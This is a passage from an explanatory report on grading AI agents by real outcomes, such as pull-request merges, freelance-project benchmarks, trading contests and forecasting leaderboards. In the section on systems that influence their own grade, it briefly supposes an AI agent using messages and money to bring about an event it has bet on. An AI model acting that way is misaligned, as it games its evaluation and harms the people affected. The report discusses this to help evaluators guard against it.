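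The mix of agents in a dataset can reverse a comparison of merge rates. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) compares pull requests with and without a line that credits a co-author. The merge rate was 55.6% with the line and 77.5% without it. But Copilot's rate was 41.9 points higher with the line, and Devin's was 26.8 points higher. Codex rarely adds the line and has a high merge rate, so it raised the average for pull requests without one. Excluding Codex changed the overall gap from −21.8 points to +23.7.

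### Why projects reject agents' work

A rejection does not necessarily mean the code was bad. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed pull requests that people had reviewed, 353 of which had been rejected. Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear agent failures, such as code that failed its tests or that a reviewer said didn't work. Another 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, such as when someone else had already made the same change or the pull request had been inactive for too long. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason.

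The 35.7% figure is a minimum, because some of the unexplained rejections were probably agent failures too. If all of them were, the share would be 69%. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, 53% were agent failures.

These reasons change how the agents compare. Peralta and colleagues drew their sample from a set of human-reviewed pull requests, and the table below applies the sample's shares to the whole set.

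| Share of all the agent's pull requests | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for a clear agent failure | 11% | 14% |
| Rejected for a workflow reason | 21% | 5% |
| Rejected for no visible reason | 14% | 10% |
| Rejected in total | 46% | 29% |

Devin's rejection rate was much higher than Codex's, but nearly all of the difference came from rejections for workflow reasons. The breakdown of reasons is based on only 153 rejections for Devin and 113 for Codex, so it does not prove that Devin's code was better, but it shows that merge rates can differ widely without a similar gap in code quality.

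Many pull requests get no real review. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, including ones that no person had commented on. In 38%, nobody had meaningfully engaged with the pull request. Another 23% were duplicates and 17% failed automated checks, while reviewers rejected only 3% for an incorrect implementation. Some pull requests were never meant to be merged, including one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Qi and colleagues found that Devin had closed 37 of its own performance fixes after inactivity, 26 of them before any person had commented.

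Reviewers may also hold AI code to a stricter standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation, once it had passed its automated checks. They were less willing when AI had written the change, for all eight types of change in the survey. For changes that restructure code without affecting what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The survey measured what reviewers said they would do, and they may have good reasons to be cautious. But if they behave this way in practice, they could reject an AI change and accept an identical one written by a person. METR tried to avoid this problem by hiding who had written each patch.

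A merge can give an agent too much credit, because people sometimes do part of the work. In 15.4% of the merged cases that Peralta and colleagues read, the agent had revised its code after feedback or a reviewer had added code directly. Nearly all of these cases involved Copilot or Devin.

Even a recorded approval may not mean the reviewer was satisfied. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology start-up, describes a reviewer who approved two changes on the condition that something be fixed first. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and the lead developer's account merged the changes without the fixes.

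### Problems after merging

Merged code can still be faulty, so later repairs offer a second grade. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted how often projects had to fix merged work by agents and by people in the first half of 2025. They first looked for bug fixes merged within 30 days that changed at least one of the same files. Such a fix followed 20.9% of agent merges and 14.7% of human merges.

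Many of these fixes were unrelated to the earlier change, because files that change often need repairs for many reasons. The researchers therefore read a sample of pairs and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the rest, counting a fix only if it repaired something the earlier change had introduced. One of the researchers checked pairs the model had counted and found that 90% were genuine. The filtering left 74 fixes for 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 for 4,063 human merges (2.34%).

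Within the same projects, the odds that a merge would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The absolute difference is small, a little over one extra fix per 100 merges. The same agent that made the original change opened about 70% of the fixes. The comparison may miss bugs that nobody noticed within a month, and it does not show whether the agents had harder tasks.

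Results like these depend on how researchers identify a fix. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared several methods of classifying later changes to agents' code. Keyword rules produced a difference between Devin and other agents that neither human readers nor language models confirmed. When three language models agreed on a label, it matched the human label 86% of the time, compared with 54% when only two agreed.

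Qi and colleagues tested more directly whether merged performance fixes made the software faster. Of the 30 fixes they ran, 18 delivered a meaningful improvement and met any specific target the agent had claimed. Three improved speed by less than the agent claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs the tests did not cover. The researchers chose fixes that were practical to run, so these figures may not apply to merged performance fixes in general.

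In one merged change that they describe, Codex wrote code for wavesurfer.js, a program that displays sound as a picture. The code was supposed to store the sound's frequencies so that the program would not have to recalculate them whenever a user zoomed in. The project's owner merged it four minutes later without comment. But the code never records which sound the stored frequencies belong to, so the program recalculates them every time anyway.

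### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

If merges measure useful work, a better model should get more of its work merged. Simple comparisons of merge rates can't test this, because different people use different models. On seven Wednesdays in July and August 2026, the merge rate was 91.7% for developers using Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.2% for those using the stronger Claude Fable 5. When *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared the models only within the same developer and project, Opus's lead shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant.

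The suspension of Fable 5 allowed a better test. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The developers had not chosen to stop using Fable 5, so Hua could treat the suspension as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes the model while the people and projects stay the same.

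Hua identified the models from a line that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add to a pull request. She followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who worked with Opus 4.8 during the same weeks and had no recorded use of Fable 5. The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

Hua needed a comparison group because merge rates might change for other reasons, such as holidays. Hua's method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison group's change from the Fable 5 users' change. The numbers below are imaginary.

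| | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended | Change when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 users | 93.0% | 91.0% | +2.0 points |
| Opus 4.8 users | 92.0% | 91.5% | +0.5 points |

Here the estimated effect of access to Fable 5 is 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 points. Hua's actual model makes the same comparison for individual pull requests:

Y = α + γ + β₀P₀ + β₁P₁ + β₃P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the pull request was merged within seven days and 0 if not. Each developer has a number α and each calendar day has a number γ, which absorb differences between developers and between days that would otherwise distort the comparison, as in ForecastBench's fixed effects model. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark pull requests that Fable 5 users opened before the release, in the first three days of access, and in the two weeks after access returned, respectively. The suspension is the baseline, and ε is the error. The estimated effect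 of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the data are compatible with a small fall, no effect or a gain of about four points.

The method assumes that without the suspension, both groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount. Hua checked this by comparing the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either. The difference should have been zero, and the estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, which is consistent with the assumption, but the estimate is further from zero than the main result, so the method can't reliably detect an effect as small as 1.4 points.

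Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer Claude models, comparing 1,208 developers' pull requests in the weeks before and after they switched. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. This evidence is weaker because the developers chose to switch, but the estimate is more precise. Hua concludes that the benchmark gains did not show up in the work developers kept.

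### What a merge rate above 90% can hide

Hua checked 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study and found that the account that opened the request had also merged it in 95% of cases. In 90% of cases, no other account had approved the change. The typical pull request took less than half an hour from opening to merging. These merges lack the independent judgement that a client exercises when deciding whether to pay for a job, and that made merged code look like a good grade.

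When developers merge their own pull requests, the merge rate can completely hide an improvement in the model. Suppose a developer needs four attempts with an older model to get a change she likes, and two with a newer one. With either model, she opens a pull request only when the change meets her standards, and then merges it, so her merge rate is 100% with both.

The rate also had little room to rise. During the suspension, Fable 5 users got about 92% of all their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could add only about 8 points. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of their Claude pull requests before the suspension but only 27% afterwards, so access raised its use by about 54 percentage points on average. If every pull request made with Fable 5 had been merged within a week, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.54 × 8, or 4.3 points, which is also the top of Hua's interval.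 The suspension study therefore can't clearly rule out even a model whose work developers always merged.

The upgrade results are harder to dismiss. Developers merged about 95% of their pull requests before switching, so the rate could have risen by about 5 points, but the upper end of the interval is a gain of only 0.2 points. However, merge rates also fell slightly among developers who did not switch. Relative to them, the change was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.1 to +0.9. Many of the remaining 5% may also have gone unmerged for reasons no model could fix. If the reasons for rejection resembled those in Peralta and colleagues' sample, agent failures would account for 36% to 69% of the unmerged pull requests, or roughly 2 to 3.5 points. A new model that prevented a quarter of those failures would raise the merge rate by less than a point, an effect that could easily go undetected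 in this comparison.

Hua looked for improvement in outcomes with more room to change.

| Outcome after the upgrades | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Merged within one hour | 0.0 points | −1.9 to +1.8 |
| Failed at least one automated check | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

The automated checks are the best evidence for her conclusion, because they do not depend on who merges the code. About 19% of the pull requests that ran checks had failed at least one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The number of merges per week has no upper limit, but its interval is wide enough to include a useful gain of 10%.

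Counting merges also treats a one-line correction and a week's work as equal. To address this, the research group Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's public Codex project. By these estimates, a contributor's merged work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of days. The estimates are not measured times, but they could reveal growth that a count of merges would miss. In Hua's data, pull requests made with Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines than the same developers' other pull requests, with an interval from −9% to +48%, so her study can't settle whether Fable 5 did larger pieces of work.

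Merges also don't show how much of a developer's time a model saves. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) describes data suggesting that recent models speed up software developers, whereas early-2025 models slowed down experienced ones. METR considers the randomised trial behind those data unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or left some of their work out. It believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured. The trial compared working with AI to working without it, so it does not contradict Hua's finding about upgrades from one strong model to another.

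Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older models could already do. Her data fit this, since the older models' work was nearly always merged and pull request descriptions hardly changed after an upgrade. If she is right, a stronger model would make a difference only once developers trusted it with harder work. She compared one week before each upgrade with one week after, which may be too short for developers to change what they delegate.

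## Paid work and profit as grades

Clients have a reason to check work they pay for, but a developer merging her own pull request may lack that reason. Several evaluations therefore use freelance work or money to grade AI systems. Each uses money differently, and often nobody pays the AI system.

| Connection with money | What decides the grade | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A client once paid a person to do the task | Automated tests or a marker | SWE-Lancer |
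| Evaluators imagine a client receiving the AI's work | The evaluators' opinion | Remote Labor Index |
| The AI system trades or sells for real money | Its profit or loss | A shop in Anthropic's office |

### How the Remote Labor Index grades a project

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and product designs. Most of its 240 projects came from Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 per project to hand over work they had already done. Each project consists of the brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's finished work (the deliverable). According to the freelancers' reports, the median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 together had cost about $144,000.

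In one project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one. The freelancer supplied a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. An agent gets the same brief and reference file, plus a list of the file formats the evaluators can open.

Three evaluators then independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

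In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5% of projects. The evaluators judged 46% of the agents' deliverables poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

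Scores have risen quickly since then. The July figures below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures come from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes them from comparisons published by Anthropic. The last column follows from the percentages.

| Date | System | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
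| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no confidence intervals. By the usual formula, Fable 5's 38 passes are consistent with a true pass rate of about 12% to 21%. The first agents' scores differed by only a project or two, so their ranking meant little. However, chance can't explain the rise from 6 passes to 99.

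Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that evaluators had graded only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, in the same suspension that Hua used for her study of merged code. Fable 5 had passed 35 of those projects. If it had failed every ungraded project, its score would have been 14.6%.

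Some of the improvement comes from better working conditions. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their work until they had fixed it or spent their budget. The budget also rose from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per word processed. The longer time limit and extra software were not enough by themselves, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and still scored only about 4%. Testing an old model under the July conditions would show how much the other changes helped.

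### Why the automation rate is a proxy label

The Center for AI Safety describes the passing standard as "a quality a paying client would actually accept". But no client sees the agent's work or pays for it, so the automation rate is a quick proxy for the real outcome.

The evaluators' standard may be stricter than a client's. They compare the agent's ring with a professional's, whereas a client would normally see only one design and might accept a slightly worse one for a tenth of the price. A client could also ask for changes, but the evaluation doesn't let the agent revise its work. The evaluators may be more lenient in other ways, because they don't have to use the result. A client who sends the design to a jeweller will find out whether the prongs can hold the stone. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgement, and some faults take longer than that to appear.

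Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work was bad enough to fail. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), so the figure is weak evidence that evaluators agree on which work is good enough. The researchers rechecked every deliverable marked as a success, which guards against mistaken passes but not mistaken failures. Evaluators could also run a useful test suggested by METR's study of code, grading a second professional's version of each project without knowing who made it. If they rejected a third of those versions, an automation rate of 41% would look much more impressive.

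The benchmark also leaves out work that evaluators would have to wait to grade, such as search-engine optimisation, where a website takes time to move up the search results. Excluding this work makes grading practical, but it removes some projects that could have been graded by their real-world outcomes.

Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge. The Center adjusted the judge's passing threshold until it passed about as much work from four older systems as people had. With the same threshold, the judge passed far too much work from newer systems.

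| Systems | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers follow relative progress. Its errors arose partly because it often can't reliably operate the software needed to inspect the work. In a project to redesign a bathroom, for example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which an evaluator can notice only by opening the 3D file.

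### Dollars that nobody paid

RLI also reports "dollars earned", the total price that the professionals had charged for the projects an agent passed. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Grok 4 earned $858 from five projects, while GPT-5 earned $1,180 from four.

These sums are hypothetical, and a high-priced project isn't necessarily hard for an AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models passed long projects at least as often as short ones. A model can produce hours' worth of digital art in minutes but fail to transcribe a short piece of music. Completing one expensive project can therefore raise an agent's earnings without showing that the agent is more capable.

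The benchmark also measures "autoflation", the percentage by which AI would lower the total cost of the projects if clients used the cheapest successful method for each. Suppose one project costs $200 and another $1,000, and an agent completes the first for $20 but fails the second. The total cost falls from $1,200 to $1,020, so autoflation is 15%.

This assumes that clients know in advance which projects the agent will complete. In practice, they would have to pay for the failures too. With a success rate of 15.8%, trying Fable 5 first on a $200 project would save an average of 0.158 × $200, or about $32, in freelancers' fees. Even if checking the result were free, the attempt would have to cost less than that to be worthwhile. The agent's budget allowed up to $150. With Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the attempt could cost up to about $83. Higher reliability can therefore make a large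 difference to whether clients would use an agent.

### SWE-Lancer and UpBench

SWE-Lancer weights its tasks by real payments but grades most of the work with software tests. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) collected more than 1,400 software tasks for which the company Expensify had paid freelancers a total of $1 million through Upwork. The payments ranged from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. In some tasks, a model writes the code, and automated tests check whether the program works for a user. Experienced engineers checked these tests three times. In the others, the model reads several freelancers' proposals and must choose the one the original manager chose.

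When a model passes a task, SWE-Lancer credits it with the full amount the original freelancer was paid. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, "earned" about $400,000 of a possible $1 million. Expensify, which had paid the freelancers, paid the model nothing and did not use its code. The tests may accept code that a client would reject, as METR found with SWE-bench Verified. For the management tasks, the answer key is one manager's decision, and a rejected proposal might have worked just as well.

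Weighting tasks by payment has an advantage, because a client decided what each task was worth before any model attempted it. But clients pay more for urgent work or scarce skills as well as for difficult work. A few large payments can also dominate the total, since a $32,000 feature counts as much as 640 fixes at $50 each.

UpBench, from Upwork's researchers, also starts with jobs that clients paid for on the site. Experienced freelancers turn each job into a list of acceptance criteria, grade the AI's work on each criterion, and explain what is wrong. Agents can use these comments to revise their work, which is closer to ordinary freelancing than RLI's single attempt. But freelancers again judge the work in place of the client, who has already paid someone else to do the job.

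In a stronger test, evaluators would offer an AI system's work to clients who still needed it and record whether the clients paid, asked for a refund or hired the system again. The evaluators would still have to decide whether to tell clients that an AI had done the work. Some clients might reject good work if they knew, but not telling them would mean experimenting on them without their consent.

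### Why finished projects do not add up to a job

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, argue that passing every project in RLI wouldn't show that an agent could replace the professionals. They examined RLI alongside two other benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval has tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations, and Mercor's APEX-Agents has tasks for investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers.

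In all three benchmarks, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. Somebody else has already decided what needs doing, while an employee often has to work that out by asking questions, learning the company's policies and responding to feedback. RLI and GDPval also supply only the information needed, whereas APEX-Agents mixes it with irrelevant files and unfinished projects. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even agents with perfect scores would alter jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

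The argument applies least to freelancers, whose projects come with less background. But RLI excludes tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with clients or colleagues, so a perfect score would not show that an AI system can do all freelance work either.

Scores on these benchmarks have since risen a great deal. The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% when Brand and Burnham wrote in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, though the test has been revised and the two scores may not be directly comparable.

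Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context they need, and Epoch AI holds them to the same standards as its staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the grading criteria. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee.

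These results fit Brand and Burnham's argument, but they don't show that missing context holds the models back. Epoch AI's work may be harder than the tasks in the other benchmarks. Giving the same models the same tasks with all the context supplied would help separate the two explanations. The results also come from one small research organisation, whose work may differ greatly from that of an insurance office or an advertising agency.

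### AI systems that trade or run a business

Profit seems to avoid the problem of imagined clients, because the system gains or loses real money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked the model into giving discounts, and it sold a batch of metal cubes for less than it had paid. A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, had far fewer loss-making weeks.

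The losses revealed weaknesses that separate tasks could easily miss, since a discount that pleases one customer may look reasonable until the shop runs out of money. But most of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the model and had no need to shop there, so a profit would not have shown that the model could run an ordinary shop.

Trading doesn't require a physical shop, so evaluators can test several models under the same conditions. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrencies for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 finished last. DeepSeek's account had more than doubled at one point, so if the contest had ended then, a different model would have won with a much higher return.

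The largest reported profits come from prediction markets. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which offsets bets on some shares rising with bets on others falling to limit the effect of overall market moves. He reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket.

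An AI system could earn these profits without forecasting better than the best people. Alexander notes that skilled human forecasters can also beat prediction markets, but they may need hours to find a mispriced contract and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI system can search hundreds of markets a week, so its profit depends on speed and persistence as well as accuracy.

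Profits also depend on competition. Alexander asked the first founder whether he could repeat his success and reach $200 billion. The founder said no, because he had already made the easy profits on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems were competing for what was left. So the same system could be just as accurate next year and earn much less.

### The same forecasts can win or lose money

A trader's profit depends on how much she bets as well as on how accurately she forecasts. For example, two traders each start with $100 and face ten contracts, each priced at 50 cents. Both correctly believe that each contract has a 60% chance of paying $1. The careful trader stakes 20% of her money each time, and the reckless one stakes 80%.

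| Winning bets out of ten | Careful trader ends with | Reckless trader ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $275 | $441 |
| 7 | $183 | $49 |
| 6 | $122 | $5 |

The reckless trader wins six bets on average, and that result nearly ruins her. But she finishes ahead if she wins at least eight, which happens about 17% of the time. Like a forecasting leaderboard, a trading contest with many entrants can therefore reward gambling.

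The careful trader's 20% comes from a rule that the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. Under this rule, a trader's money is multiplied by the probability she gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. Here, a win multiplies her money by 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and a loss by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Taking the logarithm of this ratio gives Metaculus' head-to-head score, with the market as the opponent. Profit can therefore be a sound measure of forecasting, but only if every trader follows this rule, pays no fees and can buy at the quoted price. Alpha Arena's models chose their own stakes and could trade with borrowed money, so its results reflect both their forecasts and how much risk they took.

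Market conditions are another source of error. A trader who always bets that share prices will rise makes money in a good year without any skill. Evaluators can reduce this problem by comparing each trader with a simple alternative, such as buying every share in an index, or by using market-neutral portfolios. But a portfolio that is neutral to the market as a whole may still depend on something else, such as how well technology companies do.

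### Survivorship among reported profits

Accounts of profiting from AI are subject to survivorship bias, because people who made a fortune with it are more likely to talk about it than people who lost their savings. Alexander met the two founders around an annual conference on prediction markets, where successful traders are probably overrepresented.

Luck is a more plausible explanation for the $2 million if many people tried. If every price were fair, no strategy could change a trader's expected wealth, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million would be at most 35 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck would then be a very poor explanation for a single attempt chosen in advance. But if 57,000 people each gambled $35 trying to reach $2 million, luck alone could produce one winner, whose result would be the one most likely to be reported. Far fewer people than that have probably built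 AI traders of this kind, so some real advantage seems likely, provided the founder's account is accurate.

Luck could explain the 25% gain much more easily. Suppose an unskilled portfolio's yearly result, compared with the market, follows a bell curve and typically varies by 20 percentage points in either direction. It would beat the market by at least 25 points in about one year in ten, so among 100 such companies, about ten would do that well in a given year. Alexander also acknowledges that the result could be luck, though he believes both founders.

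Alpha Arena avoided this kind of selection by naming all six models in advance and publishing every account. Reporting only Qwen's 22% gain would have hidden that the six accounts together lost more than a quarter of their money.

### When a system influences its own grade

A trader's own purchases can also raise the price she is trying to beat. She might believe a contract has a 70% chance of paying $1 but find only 100 on sale at 60 cents each. The next 100 cost 65 cents each, and the 100 after that cost 70 cents.

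| Contracts bought | Price | Expected profit if her forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 60 cents | $10 |
| Next 100 | 65 cents | $5 |
| Last 100 | 70 cents | $0 |

Her total expected profit is $15. A simulation that let her buy all 300 contracts at the original 60 cents would report $30. Simulated returns, such as those on Prophet Arena's $1 bets, are therefore a poor guide to what a system could earn with large sums.

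Her purchases can even make her appear to have made a profit. She paid $195 for the 300 contracts, but the latest price is 70 cents, so an evaluator who used that price would value them at $210 and credit her with a $15 gain, although selling the contracts would push the price back down. Evaluators can prevent this by waiting until the event resolves and each contract pays $1 or nothing.

Waiting does not help if the trader can influence the event itself. Alexander mentions bettors threatening journalists into suppressing information that would have made the bettors lose. An AI agent that can send messages and spend money could also try to bring about the outcome it has bet on. Even an honest forecast can influence the event. If a widely trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

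A system's influence on the outcome is sometimes a legitimate part of the test. A shopkeeper is supposed to affect how much customers buy, so an AI system that increases sales with better service deserves its profit. In a forecasting test, however, a system that can influence events could improve its score without predicting them any better. Evaluators can limit this by keeping forecasts private until the questions resolve, capping bets and choosing events that the system has little power to change.

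## The delay, and ways to score before the outcome is known

Evaluators who grade AI systems by real outcomes can't finish scoring until those outcomes are known, and by then developers may have replaced the system. Evaluators can shorten the wait by asking only about the near future, or use a proxy label that is available immediately. Both shortcuts depend on assumptions that can fail, especially for forecasts many years ahead.

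### How long the results take

In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute adds a new system to a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about 10 days, and to the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. GPT-5, for example, first took part on 31 August 2025, and Bastani and colleagues expected to list it on 20 October.

The preliminary rank leaves out market questions, and it can change quickly. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. The institute's own analysis, however, suggests that early ranks are robust. According to Dominus, the institute found that rankings on market questions are about as stable after 50 days as they get, with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, but that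 some movement remains, with about 70% of the systems in the top quarter staying there.

Fifty days is long enough for a developer to release a newer model. In August 2026, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash three weeks after Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). If Google had entered Gemini 3.6 Flash in ForecastBench on the day of its release, it would have reached the tournament leaderboard about four weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash came out.

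FutureEval's full results take longer. The spring tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April 2026, and the last events resolved in May. Metaculus published its analysis, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), on 2 September, almost eight months after the first forecasts. In Metaculus's survey of the bot makers, nine of the ten highest-placed respondents had used GPT-5.4. By mid-August, OpenAI was offering a faster mode of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

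Waiting for outcomes accounts for only part of this delay, since about three months passed between the last resolutions and the analysis. Developers can get earlier feedback from a running leaderboard during the season or from MiniBench, a smaller tournament that Metaculus holds every two weeks. Still, FutureSearch (2026), whose bot was leading the summer tournament at the time, calls live rankings "the slowest feedback loop in AI". It did most of its development on questions that had already resolved, which avoids the wait but risks leaking the answers to the bot.

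### Why near-term questions dominate the scores

For each dataset question in ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues ask for forecasts at up to eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. For a question with all eight horizons, the table shows how many of the forecasts can be scored as time passes.

| Time since the forecasts | Longest horizon resolved | Share of forecasts resolved |
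|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 7 days | 1 in 8 |
| 50 days | 30 days | 2 in 8 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 5 in 8 |
| 3 years | 3 years | 6 in 8 |
| 10 years | 10 years | 8 in 8 |

When a system joins the tournament leaderboard, its score on dataset questions comes only from forecasts for one week and 30 days ahead. In the July 2024 round, all forecasts for up to one year ahead have come due. The three-year forecasts will resolve next, in July 2027, and the ten-year forecasts will resolve in 2034.

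Market questions can also be slow to resolve. The superforecasters answered 90 of them in July 2024, and Dominus counted only 57 that had resolved by August 2026.

Questions that resolve early can also be unrepresentative because too many of them resolve as Yes. Suppose that evaluators ask 100 questions about whether various events will happen within five years. Each event has a 10% chance, spread evenly over the five years. After one year, about two events have happened, so those questions resolve as Yes. None of the others can resolve as No until the five years are up. If the evaluators score only the resolved questions, a forecaster who correctly said 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.81, while one who said 90% gets 0.01 (lower is better). After five years, their average scores will be about 0.09 and 0.73. Evaluators can avoid this bias by scoring each question only on its scheduled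 date, even if the event happens sooner, but this delays the results.

### Short-range accuracy as a guide to long-range accuracy

Evaluators could score only near-term forecasts and assume that the best short-range forecasters are also the best long-range ones. The assumption is plausible because both kinds of forecast require good research and sensible probabilities. Unlike the other shortcuts in this section, this one scores forecasts against real outcomes.

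However, an error too small to notice over a month can become large over a decade. Suppose a government has a 2% chance of falling in any month, and a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%.

| Period | True chance that it falls | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Ten years | 91% | 70% | 0.044 |

The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. It is more than 400 times as large over ten years as over one month, and no realistic number of one-month questions would reveal it.

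Some forecasting habits also help only over short periods. Metaculus' standard prompt tells models to give extra weight to the status quo. This is good advice for events a few months away, but a forecaster who expects little to change over 20 years will often be wrong.

ForecastBench offers a partial test because it includes the same dataset question at several horizons. Researchers can check whether the systems that did best at one week also did best at one year, but they can't do the same for ten years until the 2030s. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who work on improving long-range forecasts, allow in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the benefits of their methods may be limited to the next one to five years, though they argue that even this could save a great many lives.

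### The market price as a provisional answer

For a question on a prediction market, the current price is a provisional answer. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench to compare forecasts on unresolved market questions with the platform's price or crowd forecast from the previous day. The software repeats this every night until the question resolves, then replaces the provisional score with the final one.

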